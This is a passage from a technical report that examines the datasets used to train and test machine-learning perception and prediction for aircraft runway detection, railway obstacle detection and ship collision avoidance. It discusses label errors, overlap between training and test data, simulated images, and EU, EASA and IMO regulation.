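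The training set had 14,433 simulated images of 32 runways, about 450 per runway. The researchers decided against using thousands per runway because the views would be too alike. The simulated test set came from 40 airports not used for training. Using different airports matters because *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (Lindén, Forsberg and colleagues, 2021) found that airport location was the most critical factor to vary.

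The first version of LARD had only 103 real images, taken from landing videos and labelled by hand, and later releases have more than 1,800. One runway detector developed with LARD had an average precision of 0.76 on the simulated test images, 0.61 on ordinary real ones and 0.41 on difficult real ones. A developer who tested it only on simulated images would have badly overestimated its performance on real ones.

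*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expanded the dataset to 260 busy airports, many with several runways, and about 110,000 images from three satellite map services and two flight simulators, X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator. The team put about half of the airports in the training set and kept the rest for testing.

Their labels started from a public database of runway corners that was typically wrong by a few metres. At the image size they used, a sideways error of 3 metres moves a corner about 9 pixels when the aircraft is 300 metres away. The sources also placed the same runway in slightly different positions. To correct this, the team photographed each runway end from above in every source and trained a detector to find the corners, using 500 hand-labelled pictures. This removed a known error but made the labels depend on a second learned component. If the detector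 misplaced a runway's corners, the mistake would recur in every image of that runway.

To compare the sources, the team trained one model on each source, five models that each left out one source, and one model on everything. The model trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the rest. The model trained on everything had the best average, but it was also trained on several times as many images as the single-source models. The single-source sets were closer in size, so the X-Plane model's poor results on other sources probably come from how X-Plane draws runways.

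Another experiment tested models on images from just outside the permitted cone. A model trained only on runways inside the cone found about 57% of the runways in the surrounding band, while a model whose training labels included the band found 95%. The second model scored lower inside the cone, but largely because the score counted its detections in the band as false alarms. EASA's guidance allows for this kind of training, since a component's design ranges may in exceptional cases extend beyond its operating conditions if that improves performance.

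*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a study by Airbus and French research institutes, used real test images, whereas all of LARD 2.0's were simulated. The researchers trained the same detector on different mixtures of real and synthetic images, then tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night images from eight airports that appeared in no training set. None of the real training images were taken at night. The table gives average precision over a range of overlap thresholds.

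| Training images | Real images by day | Real images at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated, half at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with an extra loss that makes the network represent real and simulated runways alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Simulated images added about 8 points to the daytime score when mixed with real ones, and nearly tripled the nighttime score. The nighttime score was still far below the daytime one, so the simulated images did not fully make up for the missing real images. The extra loss added less than a point, which could be chance.

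The paper does not report how a model trained only on simulated daytime images performed at night. The simulated set was ten times as large as the real one and covered 199 airports instead of 19, and that variety may explain part of the improvement. The real images were labeled automatically from GPS positions, and the paper warns of errors from miscalibration and clouds.

The simulated images in this study also came from X-Plane. In LARD 2.0, detectors trained on X-Plane images did poorly on other simulators' images. In this study, a detector trained only on simulated daytime images scored 59.0 on real ones, about the same as one trained on the small real set. The two teams generated their images differently, and Chigot's detector had already been trained on ordinary photographs. Even so, poor performance on another simulator's images is evidently a poor guide to performance on real ones.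 The comparison supports EASA's preference for real test data, but 200 images from eight airports are far too few to show the reliability that a landing system needs.

### How the EU AI Act reaches transport

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for their purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety.

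For most vehicles, Article 10 applies to manufacturers only indirectly. The Act amends each sector's own law to require the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes detailed rules under that law.

| Sector | Law through which the requirements arrive | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ships' equipment | Marine Equipment Directive | 105 |
| Railways | Rail Interoperability Directive | 106 |
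| Cars | Type-approval and general safety regulations | 107 and 109 |
| Aviation | Regulation 2018/1139, EASA's founding law | 108 |

EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to these requirements. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, match the bias check in Article 10 to EASA's objective on avoiding unfair bias. Issue 2 suggests meeting that objective with policies, procedures and guidance that make staff aware of the problem. Awareness is a weak safeguard unless someone also measures error rates for different groups, such as pilots with different accents.

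The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including safety components in road traffic management, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Article 10 will not directly bind makers of aircraft, cars, trains or ship equipment on either date. These manufacturers will have to meet its data requirements when their own sector's rules include them, which in aviation depends on EASA's second proposal.

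## Railways: detecting obstacles that are almost never recorded

Railways can't easily collect pictures of people in front of a moving train, because real cases are rare and staging them would endanger the actors. Aircraft makers, by contrast, can fly more approaches when they need more runway images.

Automated metros such as Nuremberg's run in tunnels and other enclosed spaces, so they need no cameras to look for obstacles. On an open main line, people, cars and animals can reach the track at level crossings or where there is no fence, and the driver has to watch for them. *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023) cites an industry survey that rated watching the track the most challenging of the driver's tasks. Rail engineers grade automation from 0 to 4. At grade 2, a technical system accelerates and brakes the train, but a driver is still on board. Grade 3 has only an attendant,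 and grade 4 has no staff on the train.

A passenger can stand safely on a platform a metre or two from the train's path, while a bicycle hanging from the overhead wires, which has happened, is an obstacle. As well as detecting objects, the system therefore has to find the train's track, work out the space the train will pass through and recognise what is in it. As with cars, developers train detectors on examples to do this.

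### Long stopping distances and small targets

A train's braking distance is about five times a road vehicle's, according to Tagiew's team, and a train cannot swerve. If it brakes at a fifth of the 7 metres per second squared assumed earlier for cars, it needs about 275 metres to stop from 100 km/h and about 700 metres from 160 km/h, excluding reaction time.

At such distances, a person covers very few pixels. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) used a camera mounted on a locomotive, with an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 85.7 degrees. A person 1.7 metres tall would be about 18 pixels high at 100 metres and 6 at 275 metres. A lens with a narrower field of view makes the person larger in the image but misses the track on curves, so a train needs several cameras pointing in different directions.

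*SynRailObs* (2025) reports tests of four detectors trained on artificial railway obstacles. The best had an average precision of 74% within 15 metres and 48% at 60 to 75 metres. These figures are not miss rates, but even perfect detection at 75 metres would be too late for a train travelling at 100 km/h. If it began braking at that distance from someone, it would still hit them at about 85 km/h.

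Human drivers often can't stop in time either. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects German field tests in which drivers noticed a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. It also cites accident data from one European region, where drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% overall.

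### What the datasets contain

*Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) compares the public datasets and adds its own. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger dataset that the German rail company Deutsche Bahn (DB) offers on request.

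| Dataset | Size | Places | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images | 38 countries | Few labelled objects per image |
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 moments, each recorded by several sensors | Hamburg | No rural lines |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images | One test centre | No night images |
| DB dataset | 88 minutes from several sensors | Hamburg and Berlin | One 23 km line supplies most of the recording time |
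| RAIL-BENCH | 2,500 images for objects and rails | Varied | Small |

OSDaR26, a successor to OSDaR23, has about ten times as many moments and includes rural lines.

Label counts make these datasets look larger than they are, because each person gets a new label in every frame and from every sensor. OSDaR23 has 204,091 labels, but they cover 1,534 moments, or about two and a half minutes at 10 frames per second. The DB dataset has more than 7 million labels, of which 225 are for wheelchairs. A single wheelchair in view of four sensors at 10 frames per second would produce that many in under six seconds.

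The datasets also leave out much of what a main-line train encounters. OSDaR23's recordings all date from September 2021, so they include no winter scenes. The dataset has no defined operational design domain, so developers have no list of conditions to check its completeness against. RailGoerl24 is unusual in showing people on the track, including children, people with a walking disability and someone lying across the rails. But all its recordings come from one day in April 2024, and for safety the locomotive always moved away from the actors. Reversing the videos would make the train appear to approach, but it would also make the people appear to walk backwards.

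Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, has a tool that audits dataset descriptions. *Release of the Open-Data-Set* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool gave OSDaR23 five out of five for "AI readiness", a score that is meant to cover how well a dataset represents real operation. OSDaR23 contains only two and a half minutes of recordings from one city, so the score reflects its documentation more than its coverage.

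### Labelling rules and blurred faces

A labelling rule that suits one purpose can create a hazard in another. RailSem19 labels plants growing on the track as track instead of vegetation. Bätz's team trained the network DeepLabV3+ on these labels to mark vegetation, then tested it on images in which plants on the track were labelled as vegetation. Its intersection over union for vegetation was 84.7% across whole images but only 16.7% between the rails, where plants could obstruct a train. Training on labels that counted plants on the track as vegetation raised the figures to 90.0% and 60.3%. The result between the rails comes from only 65 images, but the difference is large.

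According to *RailSafeNet* (2025), RailSem19's pixel labels are also largely machine-made, with a method from 2019. RailSem19's creators estimate that most of these labels have an intersection over union well above 90%. Bätz's team excluded RAWPED, a dataset of pedestrians near railways, because its labels for people are systematically incomplete in all 135 scenes.

Faces in OSDaR23 are blurred for privacy, so a detector trained on it could learn to look for the blur instead of the person. Testing the detector on other blurred images would not reveal this shortcut. RailGoerl24 avoids the problem by using actors who agreed to have their faces left unaltered. The shortcut probably matters most at close range, since a distant face is only a pixel or two wide.

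For the DB dataset, annotators labelled objects in the lidar scans first, and software then copied the boxes to the camera, infrared and radar images. People checked the copied boxes, but an object that both they and the lidar missed would be unlabelled in every sensor's data, and a later comparison of the sensors' labels would not reveal the omission. DB itself reviewed about 5% of the data.

Claims about quality control also need checking. Europe's Rail's *Complete Data Annotation* (2025) states that the project had implemented quality checks on its labels. The later release document describes the full set of checks as a recommended framework but does not say that anyone ran all of them on the released data.

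### Adding obstacles by computer

Because real obstacles are scarce, researchers add virtual ones. In *OSDaR-AR*, Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) inserted computer-generated people, animals and boulders into real video from OSDaR23. They used lidar scans to place each object at the right size and keep it in position as the train moved. The result is 18 sequences with 1,800 frames.

The recorded train positions were inaccurate. In one sequence, a reference point placed using them was on average 89 pixels from its true position in the high-resolution image. Fitting the positions to the track reduced this error to 22 pixels, but in another sequence it stayed at about 77. The sequences also add few new surroundings, because they apparently all come from the only three OSDaR23 recordings in which the train moves for 100 frames.

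Europe's Rail instead built a fully simulated railway and placed a van, a trolley, a rock and some pallets on the track in four 30-second runs. The images can be used to test whether a detector recognises a pallet, but because none of the obstacles moves, they can't be used to test whether it can follow a child running towards the line.

### Does training on rail images help?

Two groups further trained detectors on railway images after initial training on COCO's general photographs. The table gives average precision for detecting people, as a percentage. The RAIL-BENCH tests used a looser overlap rule than the tests on DB images, so scores can be compared only within each row.

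| Detector | Further training | Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR | RAIL-BENCH | RAIL-BENCH | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| YOLO11L | RAIL-BENCH | RAIL-BENCH | 45.4 | 58.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | OSDaR23 | New DB recordings | 34.5 | 28.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | RailGoerl24 | New DB recordings | 34.5 | 35.6 |

Bätz's team kept training and test locations apart, so familiar places do not explain the gains. But the same team chose and labelled both sets of images, which may have contributed to the gains. The drop after training on OSDaR23 could come from that dataset's narrow range of scenes. It could also be chance, since the DB test set contains only 93 different people in four sequences, and two of those sequences come from the same recording.

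In *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training* (Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues, 2025), the score for detecting trains rose from zero to 2.7% after training on OSDaR23, which is still close to useless. The average for people and trains fell from 17.3% to 15.4%. The paper nevertheless describes a substantial improvement, citing train detection. These figures don't give the share of people a train would fail to detect at a fixed threshold and distance.

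### The temptation of a familiar line

A train that always runs on one line has an advantage over a car because its operator can record every signal, bridge and platform in advance. Software can then compare each new image with the recording of the empty line. Anything that differs might be an obstacle, even if no training image showed one like it. One reason the RailGoerl24 team scanned part of its test site with a laser was to allow such comparisons.

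Testing on the same line is fair if the train will never leave it. But operators divert trains around engineering works and move them between lines, and a detector that has learned one line's background may raise false alarms or miss people on another. The background also changes when someone puts up a fence or cuts down trees. An operator that relies on local training should name the line in the operational design domain and collect new evidence before the train runs anywhere else.

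Public data make this weakness easy to overlook. OSDaR23's suggested split puts recordings of Hamburg's Altona and Bergedorf stations in both the training and test sets. Most of the DB dataset comes from the line between Berliner Tor and Bergedorf, and Europe's Rail simulated part of the same route. A team could therefore train on one dataset and test on another, yet use the same few kilometres of track for both. RAIL-BENCH splits its data geographically, which is a better approach, but a score on its 500 test images cannot replace trials on the intended line.

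### Approval by comparison with a driver

Among the European rail safety standards, EN 50126 covers a system's whole life, from identifying hazards to operation; EN 50129 covers the safety case; and EN 50716 covers software. Engineers assign each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 4, dangerous failures must occur less than once per 100 million hours. For software, as in aviation, the level determines how strict development and checking must be.

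None of these standards explains how to assure a trained model. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) note in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that only Annex C of EN 50716 discusses AI, and only in general terms, so developers must derive the data requirements themselves. For example, if a train travelling at 100 km/h must stop for a person on its track, the detector must recognise people beyond 275 metres, and both the training and test data must include people at that distance.

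EU law also requires a risk assessment under a common safety method, Regulation 402/2013. The regulation lets a company show that a risk is acceptable by following an accepted code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can count as the similar system. To support such comparisons, they published 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers, who sounded the horn in a simulator whenever they saw an orange or brown cube.

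The comparison gives developers a realistic target, but these measurements supply only part of it. The drivers knew what to look for, and the cleaned data exclude the cubes they missed, so the data give reaction times but no miss rate. A detector could match drivers on average and still overlook someone lying on the track whom any driver would recognise. The regulation requires the two systems to work in similar conditions, so there is good reason to compare them separately for each kind of obstacle, light and weather.

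*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) uses explicit risk estimation for driverless freight trains. The assessment relies on redundant detection channels whose failures are statistically independent. That independence would need separate evidence if the channels were trained on the same few recordings.

### The safe.trAIn safety argument

The German project safe.trAIn developed a safety argument for a driverless regional train. According to the standards body DIN, the train was a concept that the project validated in a virtual test field. The argument starts from a list of 22 concerns about AI, such as inaccurate labels. For each relevant concern, engineers set requirements specific enough for evidence to show clearly whether they are met. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this method on a network that marks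 the track in camera images.

| Concern | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Annotators pass a test on the labelling rules, and a person reviews more than a set share of labels |
| Wrong labels | Training on deliberately damaged labels changes the score by no more than a set amount |
| Simulated images | Scores on real and simulated images differ by no more than a set amount |
| Poor conditions | The network reaches a minimum score for each listed condition, such as bad light or dirt on the lens |

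The paper leaves safety, AI and rail experts to choose every limit, so it shows how the argument works but not that any network passes. A detector that did equally badly on real and simulated images would still meet the requirement on simulated images, so developers also need a minimum score on the real ones. Real images of tracks are plentiful, but the comparison for people lying on the rails requires real recordings that developers lacked when they turned to simulation.

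Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods sufficient for the project to handle biased data, inaccurate labels, insufficient representation and faulty division into training and test sets. They report that the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with the difference between simulated and real data, unreliable behaviour in rare cases, uncertainty in the model's answers, or changes in the data after release. If simulated obstacles fill most of the gaps in a dataset, the claim that the data represent real operation well enough depends on resolving the difference between simulated and real data.

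The project also excluded one kind of change over time because it expected obstacles to stay much the same during a train's life. That is true of the human body, but new kinds of road user can appear quickly, as electric scooters did, and could end up on a level crossing.

To test detectors under real conditions, Zeller and Schnitzer suggest test tracks or a "shadow mode", in which the detector runs during normal service but does not control the train. Shadow mode would produce thousands of hours of recordings, mostly of empty track, so it could measure false alarms well but would seldom reveal a missed person. On test tracks, engineers can place dummies in front of an approaching train and build the same scenes in a simulator. Comparing the detector's results on the real and simulated scenes would provide some of the missing evidence about simulated obstacles without putting anyone at risk.

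## Ships: small vessels, sea conditions and faulty position reports

Large ships broadcast their position, speed and course by radio, which gives developers a huge record of the traffic their systems will meet. Railways lack such a record. In *Protocol before progress*, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026) started with 652 million of these reports from one month in Danish waters. But kayaks, swimmers and many small boats carry no transmitter, and they are also scarce in public image datasets.

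At sea, learned components search camera images for vessels, buoys and people in the water. They also predict where nearby ships will go, and some recommend or choose a manoeuvre to avoid a collision. People in the water are especially hard to detect. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a swimmer's head 25 centimetres tall is about two pixels high at 200 metres. A ship at 15 knots travels that distance in 26 seconds.

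### The Singapore Maritime Dataset

*Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (2016) introduced the Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD), with 32 videos from fixed cameras on shore and 4 from a moving vessel. About 71% of its 192,980 labels mark stationary objects.

Volunteers without expert knowledge labelled the videos. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Object Detection and Classification Based on YOLO-V5 with Improved Maritime Dataset*, found boxes that were too loose or cut off part of the ship, kayaks without labels, and similar boats labelled "speed boat" in one place and "ferry" in another. They corrected these errors in a new version, SMD-Plus, and trained several detectors on it. The table gives the average precision of one, YOLO-V5-L. The last column shows its results when the training program pasted copies of objects, mostly from rare classes,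 into other training images.

| Class | Labels in SMD | Labels in SMD-Plus | Precision | With pasted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel or ship | 117,436 | 125,872 | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| Boat, including speedboats | 9,460 | 14,021 | 57.1% | 58.2% |
| Ferry | 8,588 | 3,431 | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Kayak | 4,308 | 3,798 | 1.2% | 23.2% |
| Buoy | 3,065 | 3,657 | 78.9% | 80.6% |
| Sailing boat | 1,926 | 1,926 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
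| Other | 12,564 | 24,993 | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| Swimming person | 0 | Class removed | – | – |

Sailing boats have the fewest labels and the best score. All 566 of their test labels come from one video and probably show the same boat, so the score is weak evidence of performance on other sailing boats.

The kayaks come from only two of the 51 videos in SMD-Plus. One, filmed in daylight, supplies all 3,115 kayak labels for training, and the other, filmed in darkness or twilight, supplies all 683 for testing. A detector that has seen one group of kayaks in daylight could easily fail on another group in poor light. Pasting in copies helped, but it added no new kayaks. The improvement for kayaks accounts for about three of the four points that the copies added to the average across classes.

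SMD has a class for swimmers, but nothing is labelled with it, so Kim's team deleted the class. They also removed people from the "other" class, which they reserved for objects nobody could identify. At least one of those people was clearly visible. If such people remain in the training images unlabelled, this correction could make a detector worse at finding people.

YOLO-V5-L scored 76.6% on SMD and 87.8% on SMD-Plus at detecting objects without classifying them. Kim and colleagues apparently scored the results on each dataset against that dataset's own labels, so part of the gain may come from cleaner test labels.

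The split between training and test videos may also raise the scores. For example, video 1469 is in the test set and video 1470 is in the training set. If the videos are numbered in the order they were filmed, the same anchored ships could appear in both.

SMD-Plus has no separate class for fishing boats or for boats without lights, so its labels cannot give a miss rate for either group.

### Newer images and rougher seas

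Newer collections cover more kinds of scene. *Neptune-X* (2025) presents 11,900 labelled images and counts them by viewpoint, location, conditions and type of object, which makes gaps easier to find. Some of the images come from existing public datasets, so a team that trains on this collection and tests on one of those datasets should check for duplicates.

The *Ship Detection Image Dataset* contains 6,468 images taken by day and night, some showing only empty sea. Its makers kept only images that clearly show the sea surface. This removes irrelevant pictures, but it probably also removes those taken in dense fog, when a ship's crew most needs help.

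*SafeSea* (2023) used image generators to add waves and whitecaps to photographs, then tested a boat detector at four levels of sea state. Quality filters rejected 28% of the images from the better generator and 92% from the other. The editing leaves the boats unchanged, whereas a real boat in a heavy swell rolls and disappears behind waves. The images can therefore test whether a rough background confuses a detector, but not whether the detector can follow a boat that is often out of sight.

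### Errors in position reports

The radio reports come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Passenger ships and cargo ships above certain sizes must carry it, as *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2023) explains. A satellite receiver supplies the position, but people enter the ship's type and status, such as "at anchor", by hand.

Developers train course-prediction models on ships' position reports. They can also use the reports to label camera images, by marking where each reported ship should appear. A detector trained on these images would learn to ignore boats without a transmitter unless someone labelled those boats by hand.

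| Error | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | A trawler reports that it is a cargo ship | The model learns the wrong movements for cargo ships |
| Wrong status | A moving ship still reports "at anchor" | Software discards its track |
| Gap | No reports arrive for 20 minutes | The record omits a manoeuvre |
| False position | Jamming shifts a ship by 2 kilometres | The model learns a route that no ship took |
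| Shared identity | Two ships use the same number | Their tracks merge into one |
| No transmitter | A kayak crosses a shipping lane | A ship seems to turn for no reason |

According to *WAY* (2025), many studies clean the data by setting limits on position, speed or course. Such limits remove a report that places a ship on land, but not one that places it 2 kilometres too far along a shipping lane.

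Thinning the reports can also hide errors. Suppose two ships 2 kilometres apart share an identity number and their reports alternate. At 10-second intervals, the merged ship seems to jump at 200 metres per second, which any speed limit will catch. At 10-minute intervals, the same jump implies about 6.5 knots, an ordinary speed. Every published model that Raisi and Nazarzehi Had tested works with 10-minute intervals, so developers should look for such errors before they thin the data. *Maritime Vessel Tracking* (Scott and Huang, 2025) deals with missing identity numbers by calculating which known ships could have reached a reported position in time. A network then chooses among those ships or starts a new track.

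Gaps in position reports are harder to repair. The method of Raisi and Nazarzehi Had splits a track only where reports stop for more than 30 minutes. A ship at 15 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles in that time. If software draws a smooth curve across the gap, a ship that turned to avoid another and then resumed its course may appear to have sailed straight on. Gaps are also unevenly spread among vessels. *The Unsupervised Method of Vessel Movement Trajectory Prediction* (2020) examines one dataset in which a single vessel had half of the 26 long gaps.

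Cleaning rules can also create gaps in the data. *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) discards tracks with fewer than 300 reports. At the typical 10-second interval of the Danish data, 300 reports take 50 minutes. In US data with a typical interval of 70 seconds, they take almost six hours, so the same rule would remove many more short trips.

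### From a wrong ship type to a wrong prediction

*Deep Learning Methods for Vessel Trajectory Prediction based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes a procedure that keeps the reports of one ship type within an area, groups them by identity number, splits the tracks at gaps and cuts them into training examples. If developers used it to build a model for cargo ships, tracks from trawlers that report their type as "cargo" could end up in the training data.

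1. The type filter keeps the trawlers.
2. A cargo ship crosses the 50-mile area at 15 knots in 3 hours and 20 minutes. A trawler fishes there for 20 hours and so supplies six times as many examples.
3. Among examples of ships moving at 4 knots, half now come from trawlers. After an hour, the trawlers have turned round and are back where they started, while the cargo ships are 4 nautical miles further on. A model that minimises squared distance and gives a single answer predicts 2 nautical miles.
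4. In service, the model places a slow cargo ship 2 nautical miles behind its true future position. Collision-avoidance software may then choose a course that leads into the ship's path.

The test may not reveal the mistake, because the same filter lets mislabelled trawlers into the test data.

Raisi and Nazarzehi Had label each vessel with the type it reports most often, which corrects occasional errors but not a type that is always reported wrongly. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks* (2025) uses a model to fill in missing types in Danish data. The model relied more on details of the vessel than on its movements, so it might not detect a vessel that is reported as a cargo ship but moves like a trawler.

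### Tests that share ships and places

Two researchers, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, also measured how much a prediction model's score depends on whether the same ships appear in its training and test data. They tested TrAISformer, a widely used model, on the Danish data and on a month of traffic off Houston and Galveston in the United States. Its error in predictions one hour ahead was 23 to 25% lower with shared ships than with separate ones. A much smaller model's error fell by 2% or less, which suggests that the larger model had memorised the habits of individual ships.

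TrAISformer's one-hour error rose from 2.2 to 24.6 kilometres when it was tested on a part of the US area that the training data did not cover. The model divides longitude into fixed bands, and 99.9% of the test examples lay in bands absent from the training data. The small model describes movement relative to the ship's own position, and its error rose only from 2.8 to 3.8 kilometres.

The mix of traffic also differed by location. Fishing vessels made up 13.4% of the examples in the Danish training data and 36.1% in the test data. These figures count only vessels that transmit.

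Published scores for TrAISformer, a model that predicts where ships will go, use the most accurate of 16 predictions for each ship. When the model gives only one prediction, its error is 2.1 to 3.2 times as large. A crew deciding whether to turn cannot tell which of the 16 is most accurate, because that depends on where the ship actually goes.

### Learning from ships that break the rules

Under the international collision regulations (COLREG), when two motor vessels cross, the one that has the other on its right must keep clear. Suppose that vessel holds its course anyway, and the other turns away at the last moment. A model trained to copy recorded tracks like these learns that it is normal for the vessel that should give way to hold its course, just as a driving model can learn to roll through stop signs.

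Training only on encounters that ended well does not solve this problem. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (Bhattacharya, Pichardo Vicencio et al., 2026) cites a network that learned collision avoidance from "successful" encounters. If success only means that the ships did not collide, the encounter above counts as a success.

Developers could instead calculate from each pair of tracks which ship had to give way, then check whether it turned or slowed in time. They could delete the tracks that fail or replace them with manoeuvres that follow the rules. No published study appears to have measured how well this works. The filter would also remove some correct responses to danger, because a ship that seems to turn the wrong way may have been avoiding a kayak without a transmitter, or its captain may have agreed on the manoeuvre by radio.

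Some researchers avoid training models to copy recorded crews. *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a model that researchers trained by trial and error in a simulator and then tested among recorded traffic in Norwegian waters. The model followed the collision regulations where they clearly prescribe an action. The researchers attribute its weaker behaviour elsewhere to situations that the simulator had not properly represented, so the training still had gaps, though they came from the simulator rather than from recordings.

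*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that the COLREGs do not clearly define the right action in some complex traffic. In those situations, developers have no single correct label to give. Recorded traffic is also an imperfect test. In *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance*, the other ship follows its recorded track whatever the model does, so the test cannot show how a real crew would respond to the model's manoeuvre.

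### The autonomous ship code and class guidance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026, and it took effect on July 1. IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session* sets a target of 2030 for adopting a mandatory version, which would enter into force in 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. IMO also plans a phase for gathering experience with the voluntary code, and expected to start designing that phase in December 2026.

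IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* presents the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* as supporting "AI-enabled" ships, but none of the code's 24 chapters mentions machine learning or training data. The table lists the code's most closely related provisions.

| Subject | What the code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Data management that ensures accuracy, integrity and quality | Whether this covers training data |
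| Bias | Software designed to prevent "unintended bias" | What bias means and how to measure it |
| Transparency | Data sources that others can audit | What records of labelling to keep |
| Operational design domain | Stated limits, such as wind speed and wave height | How much data each condition needs |
| Collision avoidance | A means of acting in accordance with COLREG | Whether training may include tracks that break it |

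The code lacks detail partly because it is deliberately neutral about technology. It requires a risk assessment and a testing plan, which a national authority could use to demand miss rates for kayaks or swimmers, though the code doesn't require the authority to do so.

Classification societies, which inspect ships and write technical rules for them, have gone further. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) defines data quality by eight properties, including accuracy, completeness and relevance, and its recommendations for assessing a system cover data collection, data preparation and bias separately. The document is much more specific than IMO's code, but it is only guidance. It also excludes the integration of a learned component into a larger system, so it does not cover whether a missed kayak would lead to a collision.

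Its definitions are also broad. It defines data partitioning as division into "distinct subsets", which would allow the same ships to appear in both training and test data. It defines class balancing as adjusting the number of examples so that classes are equally represented. Kim's pasted kayaks would count towards that balance even though they were all copied from the same video.
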